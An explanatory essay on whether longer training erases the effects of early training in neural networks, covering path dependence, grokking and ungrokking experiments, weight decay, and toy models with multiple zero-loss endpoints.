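# Whether Longer Training Erases the Effects of Early Training

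## What would it mean for training to forget its early history?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train it, a program first gives the weights random values. The program then feeds the network a batch of examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats these steps with the next batch, often hundreds of thousands of times. This whole process is a training run, and the series of states the network passes through is its training trajectory.

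Two training runs can differ early on by chance, or because someone steered one of them for a while and then stopped. Suppose both then train for a long time on the same objective. If they finish with the same solution, the later training has erased the early difference and, loosely speaking, training has forgotten its history. If they finish with different solutions, some of that history has survived. Most of the difficulty is in defining "the same solution" and "a long time", and in specifying which early differences are meant.

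### The parts of a training run

The measure of wrongness is the loss. For a language model it is high when the model gave little probability to the word that actually came next. A deep-learning lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare writes the training loss as an average over the $N$ training examples,

$$\hat{R}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $f_\theta(x_i)$ for the network's output on example $i$, and $y_i$ for the right answer. How far this average lies from the loss on new data is a separate matter, which the lecture calls generalisation. Early history can go on affecting generalisation after it has stopped affecting the training loss.

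A single step of the simplest training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), is

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1 - \eta_t\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta_t\, g_t .$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss on the current batch rises fastest, and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The factor $(1-\eta_t\lambda)$ is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step regardless of the data. Over many steps these factors multiply to roughly $e^{-\lambda\sum_t \eta_t}$. The sum in the exponent, the cumulative decay, measures how long weight decay has acted.

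The learning rate typically rises over a short warm-up and then falls towards zero, often along half a cosine wave. Late steps therefore move the weights very little, so the number of steps alone is a poor guide to how much a run has changed them. The state of a run also includes more than the weights. Adam, the optimiser from which most large-scale training methods descend, keeps running averages of past gradients. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) lists these averages among several stores of a run's history, along with data order and the path through the loss landscape.

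Chance enters training through the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. The seed usually determines the initial weights and the data order (the sequence of training examples), but practice varies. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025), the seed controls both in one set of image experiments. For a chess-playing transformer, it controls only the initial weights, and every run reads the data in the same order. An experiment with five seeds can therefore vary both the initial weights and the data order, or the initial weights alone.

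### Why fitting the data does not settle the solution

Large networks usually have many more weights than they need to fit their training data, so many settings of the weights fit equally well. A simple example is a network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, that multiplies its input by both. If the output should equal the input, any pair with $ab = 1$ has zero loss, such as $(1, 1)$ or $(10, 0.1)$. These pairs form a curve called the zero-loss set.

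Which point on the curve a run reaches depends on where it started. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) works through this case. With very small steps and no weight decay, $a^2 - b^2$ never changes, so an initial imbalance between the weights persists however long the run. Weight decay shrinks the imbalance at the rate $e^{-2\lambda t}$ and draws the run towards the pair with the smallest weights, close to $(1, 1)$. A run that starts with both weights negative heads for $(-1, -1)$ instead, and further training will not move it to the positive pair. So with weight decay the initial imbalance fades but the sign of the weights persists, though the sign makes no difference to the output.

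In larger networks, solutions that agree on the training data can disagree elsewhere. In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI-safety researcher Evan Hubinger describes a classifier trained on blue objects of one shape and red objects of another, then tested with the colours swapped. A network that sorts by colour and one that sorts by shape would do equally well in training but give opposite answers on the test. According to Hubinger, gradient descent consistently finds the colour rule, so the existence of many solutions does not show that chance picks among them. His other example suggests that chance can matter. Researchers fine-tuned the language model BERT on the same data several times, and the resulting models sometimes performed alike on related tasks and sometimes completely differently.

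To measure how large the effect can be, Das and colleagues trained a nine-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and varied only the scale of the random starting weights. With plain SGD, a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, every version exceeded 99.5% accuracy on the training images, but accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting scale to 58.6% for the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 left this gap essentially unchanged. Adam cut it to 4.3 points in 300 passes, and SGD with a tenfold higher learning rate and strong weight decay cut it to 0.3. The low-rate recipe was a deliberate diagnostic that no practitioner would choose, and the networks were small, so the 26-point gap is weak evidence for the size of the effect in production models. But the experiment shows that a network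 can fit its training data while its starting weights still affect its performance, and that longer training does not necessarily remove that influence.

### Path dependence

Lasting influence of this kind is usually called path dependence. Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, define it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on the details of its training. They were interested in it because of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. If path dependence is high, you can learn something about the finished model by checking it halfway through training, and a correction at that point has a fair chance of lasting. But two laboratories that follow nearly the same recipe might end up with importantly different models.

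Hebbar and Hubinger describe two extremes of path dependence. At maximum path dependence, the outcome depends strongly on which circuits (parts of the network that carry out identifiable computations) form early. Those circuits vary from run to run, training never deletes them, and the model's broad properties stay roughly constant from the middle of training onwards. Predicting the result would require reasoning step by step about what the network learns and in what order. At minimum path dependence, all runs of similar set-ups come out alike, the order of learning is irrelevant, and late training often replaces old circuits with new ones. One could then predict the result from some fixed measure, such as which solution is simplest. They stress that the properties in each group could occur separately, and that grouping them rests on an unproven guess that they occur together.

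The post illustrates the contrast with three diagrams. One shows a network that has to learn features A and B. Changing the training recipe changes which feature it learns first, but it ends up with both, and the final model is the same.

In another picture from Hebbar and Hubinger, training can fork. Learning A early makes feature C easier to acquire, learning B early makes feature D easier, and C and D exclude each other, so a small change at the start can decide which of two end states the run reaches. Hebbar and Hubinger add that there may be a route from one apparent end state to the other, like the one seen in grokking (a sudden rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data), but that training stops before the run takes it.

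The remaining diagram starts with the same apparent fork, where either C or D appears and seems settled. Late in training, a component E arises and destroys whichever was there, so every run ends with E. Anyone who found C in the model before then would have reported it as stable, even though it was about to vanish.

An observer who stops watching too early cannot tell the last two situations apart, because in both of them runs split and stay split for a while. The only difference is whether a later transition exists and whether the run is long enough to reach it. This doubt applies to much of the apparent evidence for path dependence, and also to reassurances that a trait has been stable "throughout training".

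### Four levels at which two runs can agree

Whether two runs end in the same place also depends on what one compares. Comparing the weights directly is nearly always too strict, because reordering the neurons within a layer changes the weights but not the function the network computes. A better test is to measure the loss along a straight line between the two sets of weights. A rise in loss along this line, known as a loss barrier, suggests that the two networks sit in separate valleys of the loss landscape.

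For *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network at some point in training, altered the weights of one copy, trained both on identical data in identical order, and then applied this test. Changing a single weight at the very start left a barrier between the finished networks. Small changes made just 0.5% of the way through training had far less effect, and after the halfway point only very large changes, about a tenth of the scale of the initial weights, produced any barrier. Reordering the neurons to match the two networks as closely as possible did not lower the barriers. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the networks differed in more than the order of their neurons, though they grant that a better matching method might have found an alignment theirs missed.

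A looser comparison is between the models' internal representations, the patterns of activity inside each network. Hebbar and Hubinger give the example of two models that both know apples are red. One might store the fact in two neurons of its third layer and the other in an attention head of its second, yet both would answer questions about apples correctly. Kwok and colleagues compared activity in the last layers of their paired networks and found that earlier and larger disturbances made the representations differ more. Some difference remained even between pairs with no loss barrier.

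Networks can also be compared by their behaviour on the training distribution, meaning inputs of the same kind as the training data, including ones they have never seen. Equal average loss is weak evidence that two models behave alike, since they can make different mistakes at the same rate. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of language models trained with different seeds. The models started out alike, converged sharply, diverged sharply, and then slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, while the smaller ones never did, so their differences outlasted training even by this fairly forgiving standard.

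The colour and shape example concerns behaviour outside the training distribution, the level at which a model's makers have the least control. Models that agree on familiar inputs may still disagree there. In the discussion under Hebbar and Hubinger's post, one commenter guessed that path dependence is low for loss and moderate to high for particular representations and behaviours. Another, Robert Kirk, pointed out that one clear disagreement between two models is enough to show that a process is path dependent, while showing that it isn't would require them to match on essentially all inputs.

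Results about different levels can seem to contradict each other when they don't. Das and colleagues found that Adam and weight decay largely remove the effect of the starting scale. Kwok and colleagues, who also trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, found that Adam and weight decay make runs *more* likely to split after a small disturbance. Both can be right, because Das and colleagues compared accuracy, while Kwok and colleagues compared which valley the weights ended in. Two networks may well end in different valleys and still classify new photographs equally well.

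### Typical starts and deliberate pushes

"Training forgets its early history" can mean that most random starts lead to the same outcome, or that training will undo a deliberate early push. Evidence for the first claim is not evidence for the second, though people often treat it as such.

Commenters on the same post disagreed about this. One would have bet on "basically no path dependence" for most current architectures, since people replicate training results all the time. Another offered to take the other side of the bet, citing a small two-layer network trained on toy data. Ordinary training produced one boundary between the classes, and training with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights produced a different one. Applying the penalty for only about the first 100 steps produced a third boundary, which persisted for at least 5,000 further steps without the penalty.

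The second commenter argued more generally that training can be steered to outcomes that random starts almost never reach. If all but one in $10^{15}$ random starts fall into the same end state, replication will look perfect. But selecting the rare outcome takes only about 50 bits of steering ($\log_2 10^{15} \approx 49.8$), which a hundred steps with an unusual penalty can easily supply. The first commenter replied that they had the same model of training but were using "path dependence" differently. He would not use the term if the path makes no difference across the starts that the process actually produces.

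The toy experiment is modest evidence because nothing in its second stage penalised the inherited solution. Once the network fits the data and no penalty acts, little moves it, as the imbalance in the two-weight example shows. The early boundary might have faded if weight decay had continued, but we can't tell from 5,000 steps without it.

There is more evidence on typical starts. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, assembled fifty pretraining runs of small language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. They report highly consistent training dynamics, with a few outlier runs. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses variants of these models that differ only in initial weights or only in data order. In both cases, the kinds of text that contribute least to learning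 change over training in much the same way, perhaps with slightly more variation from data order. The exception is one 410-million-weight run whose training failed. With only ten seeds per size, however, these studies would probably miss rare outcomes. An end state that one start in a hundred reaches would appear in a set of ten runs less than 10% of the time.

A deliberate change to early training can have a larger effect than chance on some behaviours but not on others. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares runs of a language model with 3 billion weights, some of which practised on an artificial language of interleaved brackets before ordinary training. The average score of the ordinary runs varied by 0.5 points across three seeds, while the bracket phase added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On a test of grammar, the effect of the bracket phase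 ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, which is within the variation between seeds. The paper's comparison of practice tasks at this size averages checkpoints between steps 5,000 and 10,000, early enough that the gain might still shrink in a longer run.

Hebbar and Hubinger suggest why the strength of an early intervention could matter. If the possible solutions form separate clusters with ridges between them, the effect of a weak intervention fades and the run returns to its original course, while a strong one permanently moves the run over a ridge into another cluster. In that case, a finding that an early intervention washed out applies only to interventions of that strength.

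### After a fixed number of steps, or in the limit

Kwok and colleagues write training as one map applied over and over. If $F$ is a single step and $\xi_t$ collects everything random about step $t$, such as the choice of batch, the weights after $T$ steps are

$$\theta_T = F(\dots F(F(\theta_0;\xi_1);\xi_2)\dots;\xi_T).$$

Suppose a second run starts from $\theta_0'$, and $d$ measures the difference between the two runs at whichever of the four levels is of interest. The finite-time question is whether $d(\theta_T, \theta_T')$ is small at the $T$ where the run ends. The limiting question is whether it goes to zero as $T$ grows without bound. Because each run has its own random noise, a fair test of either question compares the distribution of results from one start with the distribution from the other.

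Whether training forgets an early difference can depend on whether we consider the limit or a finite run. Suppose the difference shrinks by a factor of $e$ every $\tau$ steps. It vanishes in the limit, but a run of $\tau/10$ steps keeps about 90% of it, so the limiting result is of no use to the people who deploy that model.

Das and colleagues use the finite-time form. Their "initialization memory" is the gap between the best and worst average test accuracy across starting scales after a set number of updates. They find that cumulative decay predicts this gap much better than the number of passes through the data does. In one set of runs, a cumulative decay of about 0.94 left a gap of 17.4 points, and about 4.7 brought it below one point. Both decay estimates ignore the taper of the learning rate, which would lower them. Das and colleagues derived such measures from simpler models and present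 them as organising principles, without proof for networks like the ones they trained.

The limiting form must also specify the learning rate schedule, because "train for longer" has no definite meaning without it. If the learning rate falls so fast that the sum of all its values stays finite, the weights come to rest wherever they happen to be, and weight decay never fully erases the early weights' contribution, even after infinitely many steps. If the schedule stretches with the run, cumulative decay grows in proportion to $T$.

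In 2022 neither form of the question had a settled answer. In his talk, Hubinger said he would "lean a little bit towards low path dependence" but treated both worlds as live possibilities. He cited grokking and work finding that gradient descent tends to favour the same solutions as sampling random weights and keeping the ones that perform well. The joint post was "mostly agnostic", and one of its footnotes mostly rejected the qualitative conclusions people draw from the sampling work. Kirk doubted that a single answer exists for all of machine learning, since some training processes are surely more path dependent than others. Hubinger agreed, and added that the degree of path dependence should therefore be seen as something to intervene on.

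## Does grokking show a late solution replacing an early one?

Grokking is the best-documented case in which a network fits its data one way and, much later, solves the same task another way. Researchers have examined the internals of some of these small networks and watched the later solution grow while the early one shrank and eventually disappeared. Whether this supports the wider claim that long training erases the effects of early training depends on what drives the change, which researchers still dispute, and on how much learning a table of sums has in common with the tasks people care about.

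### The original experiment

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to complete arithmetic tables. Each table lists the results of one operation on every pair of symbols. For division modulo 97, the symbols stand for the numbers 0 to 96, and results wrap round at 97 as hours do at 12. The network saw part of the table in training and had to fill in the rest. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it could learn that the numbers have an order only from the table's entries.

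In the best-known run, Power and colleagues trained a network on half of the division table. It got nearly all the training entries right within 1,000 steps, but it showed very little sign of learning on the held-out entries until about step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. The loss on held-out entries rose from around step 100 to around step 100,000 before it fell. Anyone who stopped the run at step 50,000 would have concluded that the network had memorised the training entries and was getting worse on the rest.

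The wait for generalisation depended heavily on the amount of data. On a table for combining rearrangements of five objects, with 25–30% of the table in the training set, removing 1% of the data lengthened the median wait by 40–50%, while the time to fit the training entries stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With larger training sets, training and held-out accuracy rose almost together, so there was no long-lived early solution to replace. On some operations, the network never generalised within the time allowed. It failed on $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97 even with 95% of the table in the training set.

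### Two solutions inside one network

Accuracy curves can't show whether the general solution forms before held-out accuracy jumps or only at the jump, or what happens to the memorised answers. Nanda, Chan and colleagues answered both questions for addition modulo 113 in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). They trained a one-layer transformer for 40,000 steps on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, using the whole training set at every step. They used AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight-decay coefficient of 1. Held-out accuracy rose to nearly 100% after roughly 10,000 steps.

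Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the weights how the finished network adds. It treats each number as an angle on a circle with 113 marks, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. For a frequency $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, the input layer turns $a$ into $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, and does the same for $b$. The middle layers combine these with the addition formula for the cosine of two angles, here $x = w_k a$ and $y = w_k b$,

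$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y,$$

and its counterpart for the sine. The output layer gives each candidate answer $c$ a score, or logit, of roughly

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)),$$

where the $\alpha_k$ are positive constants. When $c$ is the right answer, $a+b-c$ is a multiple of 113, so every cosine takes its largest value, 1. At a single frequency some wrong answers score almost as well, but over several frequencies their scores partly cancel. The main network used five frequencies. Removing any one of them from the outputs raised the loss sharply, and removing everything else lowered it by 70%.

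Because they knew the circuit, Nanda and colleagues could follow the two solutions separately through training, using two progress measures. Restricted loss keeps only the five key frequencies in the outputs, so it measures how well the general circuit would do by itself. Excluded loss, which they computed on the training data, removes only those five frequencies, so it measures how well the network could still do from memory.

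In the first 1,400 steps, the memorisation phase, training loss and excluded loss fell together while restricted loss stayed high. The network was fitting the training data without the circuit it eventually learned.

Circuit formation ran from step 1,400 to step 9,400. The ordinary training and test curves stayed flat throughout, but excluded loss rose, which means the network relied less and less on memory even for examples it had memorised. Restricted loss began to fall, and the sum of squared weights was falling too.

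Cleanup followed, from step 9,400 to step 14,000. Held-out loss suddenly dropped and the sum of squared weights fell sharply, as weight decay removed the weights that stored individual answers. So the jump in accuracy coincides with the removal of the early solution. When cleanup began, the general circuit had already been growing for about 8,000 steps, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a network wanders at random among solutions until it finds a good one.

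Cleanup seems to have been thorough. Nanda and colleagues removed the key frequencies from finished networks trained from four other seeds, and all four did worse than chance, so little usable memorization can have remained. However, the 70% improvement in the main network shows that something outside the circuit survived and did slight harm. By the end of cleanup the cumulative decay was 14, enough to shrink a weight by a factor of about a million if it received no gradient.

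All five seeds finished memorising at around step 1,400. The later phases came at different times, and each network ended up with its own set of frequencies.

### Why the late solution wins

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the replacement by what each solution costs in weights. Their networks minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{x-ent}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\|\theta\|^2,$$

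where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{x-ent}}$ is the cross-entropy, the usual prediction loss, and $\|\theta\|$ is the weight norm, a measure of the overall size of the weights. Once a network gets every training answer right, it can still lower the cross-entropy by becoming more confident. That takes larger logits, which normally take larger weights, and the second term penalises those. Varma and colleagues define a circuit's efficiency as the size of the logits it produces for a given norm. Where the two pressures balance, they expect the more efficient circuit to be the stronger one.

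Grokking then needs a general circuit that is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one general and one memorised, whose strengths gradient descent could adjust. Under those conditions, the simulation reproduced the delayed jump. The general table never grew when they made it less efficient, and there was no delay when they let both tables strengthen at the same speed.

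The amount of data determines which circuit is more efficient, that is, which needs smaller weights to produce the same logit. A memorising circuit has to store each additional example, so it needs larger weights as the training set grows, while a circuit that computes the rule needs no change. Memorising is therefore more efficient only below some critical number of examples. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and others on sets large enough that the trigonometric circuit supplied over 95% of the output. For the same logit, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the data grew and the rule-computing networks did not. Efficiency also varied a good deal between random seeds, and the best memorising networks were more efficient than some of the rule-computing ones.

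Under this account, the less efficient circuit need not disappear. In the simplified model, it may end with no weight or just less weight, depending on how fast the outputs grow as the weights grow.

### Ungrokking

If a network that has already generalised then trains on a set below the critical size, memorising becomes more efficient than generalising, and the network should go back to memorising. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. To test for it, they trained networks on the full addition table until every answer was right, then continued training on subsets of seven sizes, from 390 to 1,494 pairs (3–12% of the table), with ten seeds at each size.

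On the smallest subsets, the networks' accuracy stayed at 100% on the training pairs but collapsed on the remaining pairs, which they had previously answered correctly. The collapse came at nearly the same subset size regardless of the strength of weight decay. Varma and colleagues had predicted this too, because changing its strength changes the speed of the process but not which circuit is more efficient. They found similar collapses on many other tables.

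Ungrokking tests the effect of training history more directly than grokking does. In ordinary grokking, the general circuit might have been developing regardless of memorisation. In the ungrokking runs, the general circuit is complete at the start of the second stage and gets every training pair right, so the network has no errors to correct. The second stage only removes examples, so no new ones overwrite the circuit. If forming first protected a solution, the general circuit should have stayed. Instead, the end state depended on the current data and the regulariser. Weight decay was still acting on these networks, unlike on the toy two-layer network that kept its early boundary, and they lost the general circuit.

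However, Varma and colleagues report in their appendix that the starting network affected the result. A network trained from scratch on about 2,000 pairs ended with a held-out accuracy of about 0.7, while networks that had first learned the full table reached the same accuracy with only 800–1,000 pairs. If the data and the regulariser alone determined the result, the two figures should agree. On small training sets, networks that began from the general solution also always ended with a lower training loss than those that began from random weights, so the random starts had failed to find the better solution, at least in the time they had. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

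Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from scratch on training sets somewhat above the critical size, and many hovered at intermediate accuracy for millions of steps. One run, which they chose for display, had 1,532 training examples. Its held-out accuracy reached about 0.55 after 8 million steps, stayed there for another 10 million, and then jumped to 1 as its weight norm suddenly fell. At the paper's default settings, the cumulative decay would have been about 8,000 at the start of that plateau. That would have erased any direct remnant of the random starting weights, yet the network was still in an inferior solution. Cumulative decay therefore measures how thoroughly the old weights have faded, but not whether training has found the better circuit. Varma and colleagues guess that many of the stuck runs would have generalised fully with more time.

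### Is weight decay the cause or only the push?

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger called grokking a good example of low path dependence. He said the network "just learns a bunch of random stuff" for a very long time and then converges on the exact algorithm, so the long middle period did not matter. Nanda and colleagues later found that the general circuit was growing throughout that period, so the network was not just learning random stuff. Hubinger's main point about path dependence still holds, and ungrokking further supports it.

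A footnote to the talk records an exchange about why the network changes at all. An audience member had questioned whether grokking reveals a preference for simple solutions, since a network that is not completely certain of its answers still receives a tiny gradient, and training might merely follow it. The questioner had since asked a friend who studies grokking, and conceded that the example included weight decay and that grokking stops without it. Hubinger took this as evidence of a simplicity preference built into the architecture. When pressed, he suggested that weight decay might enforce that preference, but that the strongest hypothesis might be that without weight decay "there's just not enough of a gradient to do anything".

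How far the result generalizes depends on the role of weight decay. If weight decay itself favors the late solution, then that particular penalty is why the late solution replaces the early one, and a different penalty could produce a different solution. If weight decay only keeps the weights changing, then the architecture and the loss favor the late solution, and anything else that keeps the weights changing should also lead to it.

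Some experiments favour the view that weight decay itself matters. When Nanda and colleagues switched it off, their network did not grok. Its excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the general circuit never formed. Replacing weight decay with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, produced grokking in all three seeds at rates of 20% and 50%. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights never produced grokking. They speculate that this penalty confines computation to a few neurons, while the trigonometric circuit needs to spread it out.

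Power and colleagues found a contrary result. Weight decay that pulls the weights back towards their random starting values, instead of towards zero, also helped the network generalise, though less than the usual kind. They inferred that the suitability of small weights explains only part of the benefit of weight decay.

The footnote's premise is also too strong. The famous million-step division run used Adam with no weight decay. Several groups, including Kumar and colleagues (2024), have since produced grokking without regularisation in shallow networks trained on squared error. Kumar and colleagues explain the delay by proposing that the network begins in a "lazy" mode, in which it uses roughly the features it started with, and only later learns new ones.

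That left the question of why networks trained on cross-entropy so often need weight decay. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to rounding error. Once a network has fitted its data, the easiest way to reduce cross-entropy is to scale up all the logits, which makes the network more confident without changing its answers. Prieto and colleagues found that the updates soon line up with this direction. The correct logit eventually grows so much larger than the others that rounding removes their contribution to the softmax sum. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding a positive number smaller than $2^{-24}$ to 1 gives exactly 1. The computed loss is then zero, the gradient from the correct answer vanishes, and learning stops with the memorised solution in place.

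To test this, Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential in the output function with a function that grows only linearly. Networks with two hidden layers then grokked without regularisation on three standard tasks, including addition modulo 113 when trained on 40% of the table. Their weight norm rose substantially as they grokked, so a falling norm is not necessary for late generalisation, even though it accompanies grokking in networks with weight decay. In another experiment, the team removed the part of each gradient that only rescales the weights. One network trained this way reached 100% held-out accuracy within 400 steps without a memorising phase.

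This is close to Hubinger's guess about the missing gradient. It also weakens the efficiency account as a complete explanation, since training can favour the general solution with no penalty on the weights. Varma and colleagues had already called the reliance on weight decay their biggest limitation, and suggested that gradient descent itself mildly favours efficient circuits, adding to the effect of weight decay. That suggestion fits both sets of results, but it was speculative and doesn't explain why the penalty on absolute size failed. Prieto and colleagues' main evidence is also accuracy, which cannot distinguish a network that has deleted its memorised answers from one whose general circuit has outgrown them. The best evidence for removal still comes from networks trained with weight decay.

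### What sets the delay

Work from 2026 has focused on how long grokking takes rather than whether it happens. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports that the delay is roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate times the weight-decay coefficient. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) describes a more direct intervention, holding the weight norm at a chosen value throughout training. Networks still grokked when the norm was held above its usual level at grokking, but the delay grew exponentially with the norm. At 30% above that level, the median delay was about 28,000 steps. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) gives the law as $T \propto e^{\alpha\rho}$, where $T$ is the delay, $\rho$ is the norm as a multiple of its usual level at grokking, and $\alpha$ is about 7.5. Each increase of 0.1 in $\rho$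 therefore roughly doubles the delay.

With a shorter training budget, those runs would have looked like networks that never generalise. Any experiment carries this risk, because training has to stop at some point. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), for example, labels a run "did not grok" if it fails to reach 99% held-out accuracy within its budget of 400,000–800,000 steps. For a claim about path dependence, this label means only that the early solution lasted until the end of the run.

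The weight norm may be a proxy for the scale of the logits. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026) reports that restoring the logit scale while leaving the norm high removed 83% of the extra delay for one modulus and 89% for another. This supports Prieto and colleagues' emphasis on over-confident outputs, and suggests that weight decay speeds up the replacement largely by keeping the logits small.

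The timing is also fairly predictable. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) treats the delay as the time the shrinking weights need to reach a threshold. Its formula, calibrated on one group of runs, predicted the delay in 26 runs with other settings to within 17.7% on average, although the delays differed by up to a factor of 41. Even runs with identical settings vary by about 20%. In this set-up, chance differences between runs shift the transition modestly, and the settings account for most of the remaining variation.

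### How far arithmetic can carry the conclusion

These experiments show that a network can fit its training data perfectly, look settled for thousands of steps, and still be moving toward a different solution. They also show that a fully formed solution can disappear when the conditions that favoured it change. But features of these tasks make replacement unusually likely and easy to see.

Each table follows one exact rule, and a single circuit can solve all of it. Varma and colleagues say their explanation relies on two well-separated groups of circuits, one quick to learn but inefficient, the other slow to learn but efficient. They expect realistic tasks to involve many families of circuits with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies. Language, for instance, requires spelling, grammar and arithmetic. Replacement might then happen piecemeal, without a single visible jump, or happen in only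 some parts of a model. Efficiency is also harder to define on such tasks, because the circuits don't fit the training data perfectly.

The shortage of data also matters. Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add five-digit numbers. Training and test loss fell together when they drew new random sums at every step, but the network grokked when they restricted it to 700 examples. A language model that is trained on most of its text only once is more like the network given new sums at every step. It has less chance to build a pure lookup table, so grokking is weak evidence about whether the solutions it does build early will last.

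Grokking can occur outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images, text and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. According to Varma and colleagues, the non-arithmetic cases depended on very large starting weights, so they are weak evidence that networks with ordinary starting weights grok.

The most serious limit of this evidence is that grokking's early solution, a memorised table, fails on the held-out entries and, with enough data, is also much less efficient than the rule. Hubinger's shape-and-colour classifier is a harder case, because neither of its two rules fails on new examples of the same kind. Grokking gives a reason to expect the more efficient rule to win eventually if the difference in efficiency is large. If the two are about equally efficient, the nearest evidence is from Varma and colleagues' runs around the critical dataset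 size, where the result varied with the random seed and the network's earlier training, and some runs needed more than ten million steps to settle.

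## Do all runs end at the same solution if trained long enough?

Runs generally don't all end at the same solution, even if weight decay acts forever and the training steps have no noise. Some simple models have a single endpoint that every run reaches. In others, the endpoint depends on the weights the run had when it first fitted the data, and further training increases the difference between runs.

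Training with weight decay has a fast phase, in which the network fits its data, and a much longer slow phase, in which weight decay moves it along the set of zero-loss solutions. Weight decay favours the solution in this set with the smallest weights, but the run can stop before reaching it because at each moment it moves only in the direction that shrinks its weights fastest from where it is.

### Where every run does arrive

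Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, trained a model that multiplies three inputs by three weights and adds up the results. The only training example was the input (1, 1, 1) with target 3, so any three weights that sum to 3 fit it perfectly. These solutions form a plane. Four runs with different starting weights each moved quickly to the plane and then directly to (1, 1, 1), the point on it closest to zero.

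*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) shows that the answer depends on weight decay for any linear regression that can fit its data exactly. Without weight decay, a run stops at the zero-loss solution nearest its starting weights, so the result always depends on where it started. With weight decay, that dependence shrinks by a factor of $e$ for every unit of cumulative decay, and all runs approach the same solution. They do so because a linear model's zero-loss set is flat and the weight norm is bowl-shaped, so the norm has only one minimum on the set. Neural networks multiply weights together, which curves the set. The norm can then have several local minima on it, and different runs may end at different ones.

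### A model with two endpoints

Suppose a model computes $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, and its only training example is the input (2, 1) with target 1. It fits this example perfectly whenever $2b_1 + b_2 = 1$. If $b_1$ and $b_2$ are themselves the weights, weight decay takes every run to $(b_1, b_2) = (0.4, 0.2)$.

Now suppose that each coefficient is the product of three weights, $b_i = u_iv_iw_i$, as in a three-layer network where each input has its own channel. The cheapest way to produce a given $b_i$ is to make its three weights equal in size, at $|b_i|^{1/3}$ each, and their squares then sum to $3|b_i|^{2/3}$. So weight decay in effect penalises

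$$|b_1|^{2/3} + |b_2|^{2/3}.$$

For networks of this kind with $L$ layers, the exponent is $2/L$, as Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) recount in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*.

Along the part of the zero-loss set where both coefficients are positive, the penalty is $b_1^{2/3} + (1-2b_1)^{2/3}$. Its slope is zero where $1 - 2b_1 = 8b_1$, at $b_1 = 0.1$, and that point is a maximum. The penalty falls away on both sides of it:

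| $b_1$ | $b_2$ | Penalty | Output on (2, 1) | Output on (1, 0) | Output on (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.08 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

A run that fits the data with $b_1$ above 0.1 ends at (1/2, 0), the favoured solution. A run that fits them with $b_1$ below 0.1 ends at (0, 1) and stays there, although its penalty is more than 1.5 times as large. Both runs have zero training loss, but they give different answers on other inputs. The first outputs 0.5 on (1, 0) and 0 on (0, 1), while the second outputs 0 and 1. The first input is always twice the second in the training example, so training doesn't determine which of them the model should rely on. Hubinger's classifier has the same ambiguity with colours and shapes.

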